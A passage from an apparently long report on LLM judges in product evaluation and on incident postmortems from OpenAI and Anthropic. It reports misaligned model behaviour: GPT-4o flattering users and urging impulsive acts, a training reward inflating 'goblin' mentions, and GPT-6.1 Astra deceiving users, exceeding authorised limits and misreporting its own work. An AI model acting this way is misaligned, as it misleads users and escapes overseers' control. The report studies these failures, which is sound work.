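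The perfect score on severe cases is weaker evidence than it seems. The 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate goes as low as 73.5% for an evaluator that caught 12 out of 12, and as low as 95.4% for the largest group, which had 79 cases. These intervals apply only to failures as blatant as the ones in the test. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the evaluators now miss, or how many failures of any kind they miss on live traffic.

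The three changes also didn't work for every evaluator. Five more evaluators, which checked whether a response followed its instructions, still flagged between 2% and 21% of benchmark cases at their best settings. Rohlfs and colleagues attribute this to the long and varied instructions in each conversation, which no fixed rubric can list. They now prefer to build a separate evaluator for each of the most important instructions. They didn't test the three changes separately on the other 21 evaluators, so other companies can't tell from this study which one to try first.

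### What softening a rubric changes

A softer rubric changes what the judge measures as well as how many responses it flags. The sycophancy judge used to flag excessive praise, and now flags only responses that excessive praise clearly dominates. A response with a few gushing sentences may now pass because the definition has changed rather than because the judge has become more accurate.

The evaluator for shallow reasoning flagged 55% of benchmark cases before the changes and 0.12% afterwards. On a dashboard, its pass rate would have jumped from 45% to nearly 100%, even though the responses were the same.

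The new definitions are probably better for MagicSchool's queue. The team wrote down the decision each evaluator should support, and an analyst who reads about slightly too much praise is unlikely to change the product. But some of the 99% reduction may come from this narrower definition of failure. A reviewer who applied the old rubrics strictly would probably have called more of the original 4,002 flags real.

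Requiring a failure to dominate the response would be a mistake for some products. If the shop's assistant writes four correct sentences and one that wrongly promises a 30-day refund, the error doesn't dominate the reply, but the shop still has to honour the promise. MagicSchool didn't apply this requirement to any evaluator in its most serious category, which covers student safety, discrimination and factual errors.

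A judge tuned to keep the analysts' queue short is also poor at comparing versions, and MagicSchool uses its evaluators for both. At the median rate of 0.04%, an evaluator flags one case in the whole benchmark. If a new version doubled that rate, the evaluator would typically flag two. To detect that doubling 80% of the time, a team would need about 59,000 outputs from each version. A team could use the soft rubric for the queue and the strict one for comparisons, or compare versions by how often the panel's runs disagree.

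### Do judge scores predict user outcomes?

A judge can agree with experts about every reply and still fail to predict whether customers will prefer a new version. To test whether its judge predicts this, a company needs both the difference in judge scores and the A/B test result for each of a set of past changes. Only a handful of companies have published even roughly comparable data.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has compared judge scores with customer satisfaction. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps customers whose bank cards haven't arrived. Several judges check its conversations for things such as whether it verified the customer's information. On held-out examples, four of these judges matched the majority verdict of three analysts between 73% and 89% of the time. The judge that reached 89%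 got 24 of 27 examples right, while always giving the more common verdict would have got 21 right.

Nubank tested ten versions of the agent against its old support system. It measured satisfaction with a survey score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. The two best versions reduced the average failure rate the judges measured by 20 to 25 points and raised the survey score by 37 points. Another version hardly improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

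The result is encouraging, but the versions differed in much more than their prompts. The old system could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person, while later versions could track a card and order a replacement. Those tools would both please customers and improve the judges' scores. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* shows how misleading this can be. In its example, judge scores don't predict outcomes within either of two groups of changes, but combining the groups gives a squared correlation of 0.81. The Nubank data therefore don't show that its judges could choose the better of two similar prompts. The data also leave out the versions that the judges had already rejected.

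In a follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to test changes before real customers saw them. Across four versions of the card agent, the judges' scores on simulated and real conversations had a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.99. Judges produced both sets of scores, so the comparison tested the simulation, not whether the judges' scores predict satisfaction.

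The team then used simulations to choose a cheaper, open-weight model as the test candidate for a broader card-management agent. The judges found fewer incomplete conversations than with the model in service (23% against 38%), but many more failures in retrieving information (35% against 2%). The team improved the prompt to reduce the retrieval failures and ran an A/B test. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, while satisfaction didn't change measurably. The simulations helped the team find a good candidate, but it is hard to say which of the judges' scores should have predicted the A/B result.

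Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, ran a more demanding test at Meta. They checked offline scores against A/B results for a conversational assistant, using 157 comparisons from seven experiments. Five of the evaluators, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checkers, were already in use at the company. The worst of these five correctly predicted none of the significant rises and falls in user engagement. The best correctly predicted 49% of them, and 44% of its predictions were right.

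Their own method did better, using a classifier trained to predict whether a user will come back within six hours instead of an ordinary LLM judge. A formula fitted to past A/B tests adjusts the classifier's scores, using details such as whether the new model belongs to a higher capability tier than the old one. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, 77% of the adjusted predictions were right, and none pointed in the wrong direction. Without the adjustment, 33% were right, and 31 of the 72 predictions pointed in the wrong direction.

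Nearly all of that gain came from comparisons between models in different tiers. When the models were in the same tier, which is closer to choosing between two prompts, 60% of the adjusted predictions were right, compared with 58% of the unadjusted ones. The target is also imperfect, since more engagement doesn't always mean better answers. A user may come back within six hours because the first answer was wrong.

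*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* also tested a judge on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After a correction for noise, differences in its ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in how much a new headline changed clicks. The judge measured clarity while the A/B tests measured clicks, and a vague headline can make people click out of curiosity. Using a judge's accuracy ratings to predict sales would have the same problem.

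Even when judge scores predict outcomes well, most decisions still need an A/B test. In a worked example from the same paper, judge scores explain 60% of the variation in outcomes, and the team accepts a 10% risk of shipping a change that doesn't help. Under the resulting rule, the team ships 14% of changes without an A/B test, drops 6%, and tests the other 80%.

Some reports of success depend on an easy comparison. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines LLM judges that predict which of two web page designs will win an A/B test. Published collections contain mostly tests that the new design won, so a judge that always picks the new design is right about 75–85% of the time. The paper's best method had an inconclusive result on new tests. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Netflix reports that explanations screened by judges led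 members to watch more titles that were new to them. The control group saw no explanations, so the test can't show that higher-scoring explanations worked better than lower-scoring ones.

Netflix has more direct evidence for its show synopses. Its judges agree with creative writers at least 85% of the time, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Among synopses for the same show, those with higher scores tended to attract more viewers and lose fewer of them soon after they started watching. Comparing synopses within a show removes the effect of the show's popularity. But Netflix didn't vary the scores at random, so something else about the higher-scoring synopses may have attracted the viewers.

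### Calibrating a judge to a more expensive standard

A company that can measure the outcome it cares about on a small sample can use that sample to convert judge scores into estimates of the outcome. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five versions of a chatbot, one of them deliberately unhelpful. They used GPT-5 as the reference standard, which cost 16 times as much as the judge being calibrated.

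The method first learns to convert judge scores into estimates of the expensive labels, assuming that a higher score never means a worse answer. It can also allow for response length. It then uses a small sample of each version's answers to test whether the converted scores for that version are too high or too low on average. With expensive labels for 5% of the prompts, about 250, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the method's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

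The separate check showed that the converted scores for the unhelpful version's answers were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method gave no estimate of that version's quality.

However, the experiment shows only that a cheap judge can imitate a more expensive one. Landesberg and Narayan intend the method for outcomes such as user satisfaction, but the experiment used GPT-5's labels instead. A satisfaction survey would be noisier, and only some customers would respond. The method also needs an outcome for each answer, which A/B tests on sales or retention often can't provide.

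### Failures that nobody flagged

Field studies reveal practical problems that experiments on balanced test sets can miss, such as the hours that analysts spend on false flags. They reveal much less about failures that the judge passes. A team that reads only flagged outputs can calculate the precision of the flags, but not how many failures the judge missed. A low number of flags could therefore mean that the product is good or that the judge misses its faults.

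The direct remedy is to read a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed, but this takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If people read 3,000 passed outputs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate among passed outputs is below about 0.1%. In a service that handles a million messages a month, that would still allow up to about 1,000 missed failures a month. A team can read more outputs on risky topics, but then it may overlook problems it didn't expect.

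A/B tests can also miss faults. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits as programmers type. It sometimes placed the right code one or more lines away from where it belonged. Neither the offline benchmarks, some of which used LLM judges, nor the online experiments detected these errors. The team found them by using the product, then created a small set of test cases for such failures. These tests can catch the same faults in later versions, but somebody has to notice a fault before a test can be written for it.

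If a company ships changes on judge scores alone, failures the judge missed become harder to find. The company has no A/B results for the changes the judge approved, so it can't tell when high scores stop leading to better outcomes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* recommends still sending a random share of those changes to A/B tests.

Even then, the company has to choose an outcome that reveals the failure. A headphone customer who is told she has 30 days and will get a full refund will probably leave the chat happy, without asking for a person. That conversation would be a success on both of Nubank's measures. The shop would learn of the mistake only if she returned the headphones, disputed the smaller refund, and somebody traced the dispute back to the chat.

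## Incident reports from flagship systems

When a fault gets past a company's checks, users are often the first to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such cases in ChatGPT and Claude. The companies mostly don't specify which evaluations used an LLM judge, so the accounts are not evidence that judges were to blame. Most of the faults got through because the tests didn't cover the faulty behaviour or the affected traffic, so a more accurate judge would not have been enough to catch them.

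### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

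The update did well on offline evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new version.

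Some of the experts who try each model by hand said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI says this testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. Either way, OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts.

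The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. A flattered user leaves the chat happy, as does the headphone customer who is told she will get a full refund. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in the test too.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and users complained almost at once. By Sunday the company had moved to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor. A release gate that only compares each version with the last can't detect a fault that both versions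 share.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and has since reported sycophancy measurements for later models. It also said it would give more weight to manual testing and let some users try new versions early. Its most important promise was to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or testers' impressions.

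### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
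- From August 25, a configuration error on some servers made very unlikely words probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply.
- Another change in late August exposed a fault in the software that prepares code for Google's TPU chips. It could make the model overlook the most probable next word. A workaround from 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

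Anthropic usually checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. Its evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that looks mainly at the final result may miss it. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

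Users had a better chance of noticing because they send many requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of getting at least one bad response. The actual faults were more concentrated, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

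The complaints were hard to interpret, though, because different bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users saw nothing wrong. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

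Anthropic corrected the routing and undid the other two changes. It then developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which ordinary code can run without a judge.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code users had a similar experience in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping causes, this time in the product built around the models.

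On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting showed slightly lower intelligence on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users said the program felt less intelligent, and most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

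On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude gradually lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

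On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions in the evaluations the team chose. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

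Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations were in the broader set or how large their margins of error were. In a large set, one evaluation may show a drop by chance, but this drop appeared with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A suite of 150 questions would usually miss a difference this small, as the earlier arithmetic on comparing prompts shows.

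Anthropic was slow to accept that there was a problem. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, its early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Meanwhile, users were collecting their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had moved away from researching code before editing it. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found. A drift alert could also use this kind of evidence, since ordinary code can count how often an agent reads files before it edits them.

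Anthropic said more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as customers. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed the prompt, and to release more gradually any changes that might reduce intelligence.

### Why the checks missed these faults

Four causes account for most of the misses: nobody measured the quality that got worse, the test was too insensitive to show the change, the fault affected only a small slice of traffic, or the company gave good metrics more weight than people's doubts. The table matches these causes to the seven faults. The times run from release to the first fix or reversal, and the last two columns are judgments based on the companies' accounts.

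| Fault | Time live | Main cause of the miss | Could a better judge have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 4 days | Unmeasured quality; good numbers outweighed doubt | Yes, with a rubric for sycophancy and a team willing to act on it |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Small slice of traffic | Only with enough outputs from those servers |
| Stray characters | 8 days | Small slice of traffic | A simple code check would do |
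| Overlooked most probable word | About 9 days | Insensitive tests | Perhaps, if it saw mistakes that Claude later corrected |
| Less reasoning by default | 34 days | None; the tests showed a loss | No |
| Repeated loss of old reasoning | 15 days | Small slice of traffic | Only if the test resumed an idle session |
| Brevity instruction | 4 days | Insensitive tests | Somewhat, but broader tests mattered more |

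The lower reasoning default doesn't fit any of the four causes. Anthropic measured the loss of intelligence and accepted it for shorter waits, then learned that users preferred the higher intelligence. Its evaluations may have understated the loss, but an LLM judge can't measure how much intelligence customers would give up for speed.

#### Qualities that nobody measured

OpenAI could have measured sycophancy before the April launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. A judge with a suitable rubric might well have caught the change, but one that only picks the more helpful of two replies could have preferred the flattering one, as users did in the A/B test.

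Rubrics are harder to prepare for behavior that nobody expects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI found the increase in November 2025 while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had asked for the two words to be included in the check.

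The habit was strongest in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them about 80 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward meant to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting.

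OpenAI doesn't say whether an LLM judge supplied the reward. If one did, a better judge might have prevented the habit. A team could detect the habit before release by comparing how often each word appears in the outputs of the old and new versions, without having to guess which word will become a problem.

#### Tests that were too insensitive

A more accurate judge makes a test more sensitive, because its scores shrink real differences less. But no judge can detect a loss on tasks that the suite leaves out. Anthropic found the harm from its brevity instruction by running a broader set of evaluations, and it doesn't mention any change in how it scored the answers.

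A judge could be more useful for mistakes that Claude makes and then corrects. A test that checks only whether the final code works would pass such a session. A judge that reads the whole session might detect that Claude made more of these mistakes than usual, if its rubric covers them.

#### Faults in a small slice of traffic

Suppose the shop runs its assistant on two kinds of server. One kind handles 0.8% of traffic, and its answers have a true pass rate of 70% instead of 80%. The judge's raw pass rate is then 72% on those answers and 78% on the others, and the overall raw pass rate falls by 0.05 percentage points. The shop could reliably detect the difference with about 800 judged answers from each kind of server. If it drew one random sample from all its traffic, it would need about 100,000 answers to include 800 from the faulty servers.

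In the autumn of 2025, users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the company's own use of the product nor its main metrics had shown a problem. The team evaluated the model separately on each type of hardware and found that some older machines performed slightly worse. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions.

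The team found no single large fault and attributed the complaints to a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex, such as long sessions in which the model repeatedly had to summarise its earlier work. Some of the decline users noticed may therefore have come from their own changing habits, and a judge that scored a fixed set of short tasks would not have shown it.

To catch the loss of old reasoning in Claude Code, Anthropic would have needed a different test, one that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns. Anthropic called this usage a corner case. But Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, had 11 such sessions open when he read the account, and estimated that he spent more time in stale sessions than in new ones. A team could find such cases by checking how customers use the product before designing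 its tests.

Company staff may not use the product the way customers do. Both Anthropic and the Codex team responded to complaints by moving more employees to the public version. That makes staff more likely to encounter the faults customers do, but probably not the rarest ones. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) relays that the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the usual protections and the model made a mistake with the setting that identifies the user's home folder.

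#### Good numbers and human doubts

Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers. A more accurate judge wouldn't fix this if the team still ignored anything that hadn't been scored. OpenAI had to change its launch rule instead.

A judge could still help a team investigate a doubt. If testers say that a new version feels off, the team can ask them for twenty examples, write a rubric for the problem and use the judge to count how often it occurs in each version. That might have taken OpenAI a few days. Not every doubt should stop a release, because testers probably also object to changes that turn out to be harmless, though none of these accounts reports how often.

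### Whether the companies kept their promises

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and the other on reporting what it had done.

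Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, notes that the model was less prone to laziness, but OpenAI blocked it anyway. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had mainly used its tests for deception to track progress, so this is good evidence that the company has, at least once, kept its promise to let such problems stop a launch. Pearl doesn't say whether an LLM judge scored the evaluations.

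The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was an imperfect standard, though. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model, which was already public, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites this result and argues that governments should assess such models. In Jackson's view, a private company with strong commercial reasons to release a model shouldn't decide alone.

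The evidence about Anthropic is more mixed. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. When the Claude Code complaints arrived in 2026, it could immediately rule out those systems as the cause, which may mean the new evaluations were working. But its evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults in the product itself.

Anthropic also promised in 2026 to improve Code Review, a tool in which Claude checks proposed code changes. It is the closest thing to an LLM judge in the three accounts, although it assesses code rather than a product's replies. When engineers later ran the tool on the changes that had caused the loss of old reasoning, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 succeeded when it could see all the relevant code, so the company began giving the tool more of that code. A better reviewer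 can help, but this was one bug that people had already found, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the newer model raised on other changes.

The Claude Code team now relies heavily on such reviews. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude was writing roughly 90% of the team's code by October 2026, and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The number of rounds doesn't show how many faults the reviews catch. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Anthropic runs the promised evaluations for every change to the prompt. InfoQ reports that one user found brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

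### Faults and successes that go unreported

A fault appears in an incident report only if it gets past the checks, somebody notices it, and the company finds the cause and chooses to publish. The published cases therefore overrepresent faults that users can see, such as flattery or forgetfulness. A wrong answer that sounds right may never lead to a complaint. Companies also differ in how much they disclose, so a company with no published incidents may have had as many faults as one that publishes them.

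In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports from the previous six months. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI uses "misalignment" to mean unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. Regular reports like these should make the public record less dependent on users' complaints, although the company still decides what to include.

The public rarely learns about releases that a gate blocked. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, but it was a major model with a planned launch date. A blocked prompt edit would be unlikely to make the news. If a company has published three incidents, its gate may have caught three other bad releases, which is half of the total, or 300, which is 99%. The incident reports would be the same in both cases.

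## Judging models as capable as the judge

When a lab tests its newest model, it often has no stronger model to act as the judge, so it may have to use an older version, a rival's model or the new model itself. A judge that can't solve a problem may not be able to tell a right solution from a wrong one, and it may favour answers that resemble its own. Human labels can correct a weak judge's errors, but if the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, using it can at best halve the number of labels the lab needs. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several results that rely on LLM judges, but they report the scores in much more detail than the judges' accuracy.

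### Why a weak judge saves few labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how many human labels a judge can save. It considers a lab that wants to know one model's true pass rate, where every output either passes or fails. The lab has trusted labels for a small random sample and can ask the judge to score as many other outputs as it likes. The lab then uses the labels to remove the judge's bias.

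Dorner and colleagues prove that the most precise unbiased method is again PPI++ with the best weight. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For the headphone shop's judge, ρ is 0.58. The managers' 200 labels are therefore worth about 300, however many replies the judge scores.

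The main result is that if a judge is right at least half of the time, but no more often than the model it is judging, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each label.

If a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, at most half of its failure flags are real. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets ten wrong. The judge then makes at least ten mistakes in grading the answers. If it catches all ten wrong answers, its mistakes are all false flags, so it also flags at least ten right answers. If it misses four wrong answers, it catches six, and at least six of its mistakes are false flags.

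The squared correlation, ρ², is the product of two factors. One is Youden's J, which can't exceed 1. The other is the share of failure flags that are correct plus the share of passes that are correct, minus one. Since at most half of the flags are correct, this second factor can't exceed 0.5, and neither can ρ². A judge that catches all ten wrong answers and also flags ten right ones has a ρ² of 0.495.

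"No more accurate" refers to the task at hand, not to general ability, so the limit can apply to an ordinary product too. The table shows what happens if the shop's assistant improves while the judge keeps its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%:

| True pass rate | Share of verdicts the judge gets right | Most that 200 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 301 |
| 90% | 88% | 264 |
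| 95% | 89% | 236 |

In the first row, the judge is right more often than the assistant, so the limit of two doesn't apply, but the judge still falls well short of it. In the other rows, the assistant is more accurate than the judge, and each verdict is less useful.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the gains on real benchmarks. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, a label was always worth less than two labels without a judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a label was worth more than two only when a leading model judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes/no verdict increased the gains slightly. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, a label was then worth slightly more than two for Llama 3 70B, but still less than two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

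A lab that needs 1,000 expert labels without an LLM judge would still need at least 500 with one. The judge could save up to half the labelling bill, which is worthwhile if experts charge by the hour.

### How a weak judge can reverse a ranking

A lab that uses the judge without any labels may rank its models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, so it is 85% accurate, but it scores 95% because it shares the judge's other 15 mistakes. Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, so it is 95% accurate, but it scores only 85% because it shares just five of the judge's mistakes.

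Dorner and colleagues prove that on yes/no questions this reversal is complete whenever every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet that condition. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the ten leading models on that test, it got the ranking badly wrong but did not fully reverse it.

High agreement with the correct labels gives little protection against misranking models. If a lab knows only that its judge is right on 85% of each model's outputs, the judge could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only a gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right ranking. Leading models often differ by two or three points, and ranking those with certainty would take agreement above 99%. Most judges will do better than this worst case, but reversals do happen. In Fiedler's biology test, both judges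 preferred the less accurate model.

### When a weaker judge can succeed

The limit of two depends on assumptions that a team can change. One is that the labels are for outputs of the model under test. The shop drops this assumption when it reuses an old calibration set with the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it then has to assume that the judge makes the same errors on the new version.

The limit also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If judging is easier, the judge can make fewer mistakes than the model, and the limit rises in proportion. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four, and one that makes a quarter as many could make it worth up to eight.

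The simplest way to make judging easier is to give the judge a reference answer. A judge that can't solve a maths problem may still be able to compare a model's numerical answer with the reference. The reference has to be right, though, and for the hardest problems a lab may have to pay an expert to write it.

Tools can also help. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes ordinary judges, which go straight from an output and a fixed context to a verdict, from judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks. A judge that runs a program doesn't have to work out from the code whether it would crash, which can be as hard as writing the code.

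Narrow rubrics also reduce the difficulty. The shop's judge doesn't have to be better at customer support than the assistant to check whether a reply mentions the 15% fee. Most product teams can ask questions like this because they have a policy page, a database or a list of required steps. But a narrow rubric covers only the failures that somebody anticipated, and a lab testing a new model also wants to find unanticipated ones.

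A team can also train a specialist judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many developers now prefer smaller models trained on examples of judging to large general models, because the small ones do better and resist common biases. It also examines how well such judges age, which matters at the frontier because a judge trained on last year's answers has to grade this year's. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) argues that more sophisticated answers require stronger judges.

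### Whether judges favour their own answers

Zheng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that judges might favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) traces the main early evidence to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who showed in 2024 that language models could recognise their own text and tended to prefer it.

Early measurements of self-preference relied on the win rate alone, which can't separate bias from quality. A strong model that picks its own answer over a rival's 60% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better.

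*Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by adding "gold judgments", which stand in for the real quality of each answer. It measures self-preference as the gap between the judge's scores for its own answers and the gold scores for those answers. If both average 8 out of 10, the gap is zero and the judge's high scores for itself are fair.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out a subtler confusion, between self-preference and ordinary error on hard questions. A judge's own answer is often wrong because the question is hard for it, and a judge makes more mistakes of every kind on hard questions. The paper therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability. If the figures were 55% and 50%, only the five-point difference would count as self-preference.

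Judges can rate their own answers either higher or lower than other judges do. *UDA* (2025) measured this difference on Arena Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions, and found that it ranged from −38% to +90%. The comparison can't show which ratings were right, because the other judges have biases too.

Part of self-preference may come from labels that tell the judge who produced an output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, so that writing style couldn't reveal the source. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, leaving a small effect in the opposite direction. Scores rose when a label said the selection was the judge's own and fell when it attributed the selection to another model, whether or not the label was true.

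A team can remove one source of bias simply by keeping model names out of the judge's prompt. But the judge may still respond to a familiar style in ordinary text.

A judge may favor models from its own company even when it isn't scoring its own outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this bias separately from self-preference by never having a judge score its own outputs. The paper cites earlier work that found the bias after adjusting for quality, and other work that found it when judges followed a rubric.

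When a lab compares two versions of its own model, some of this bias should cancel because the judge is related to both. It won't cancel fully if the judge is closer to one of them. If a lab's newest model judges itself against an older one, any self-preference will make the improvement look larger.

### A test of research judgment

The hardest case is work that has no reference answer and can't be checked by running code. Labs want AI systems to take over part of AI safety research, and somebody would have to decide which proposed projects are worth doing. The benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could make that choice.

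Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussing them.

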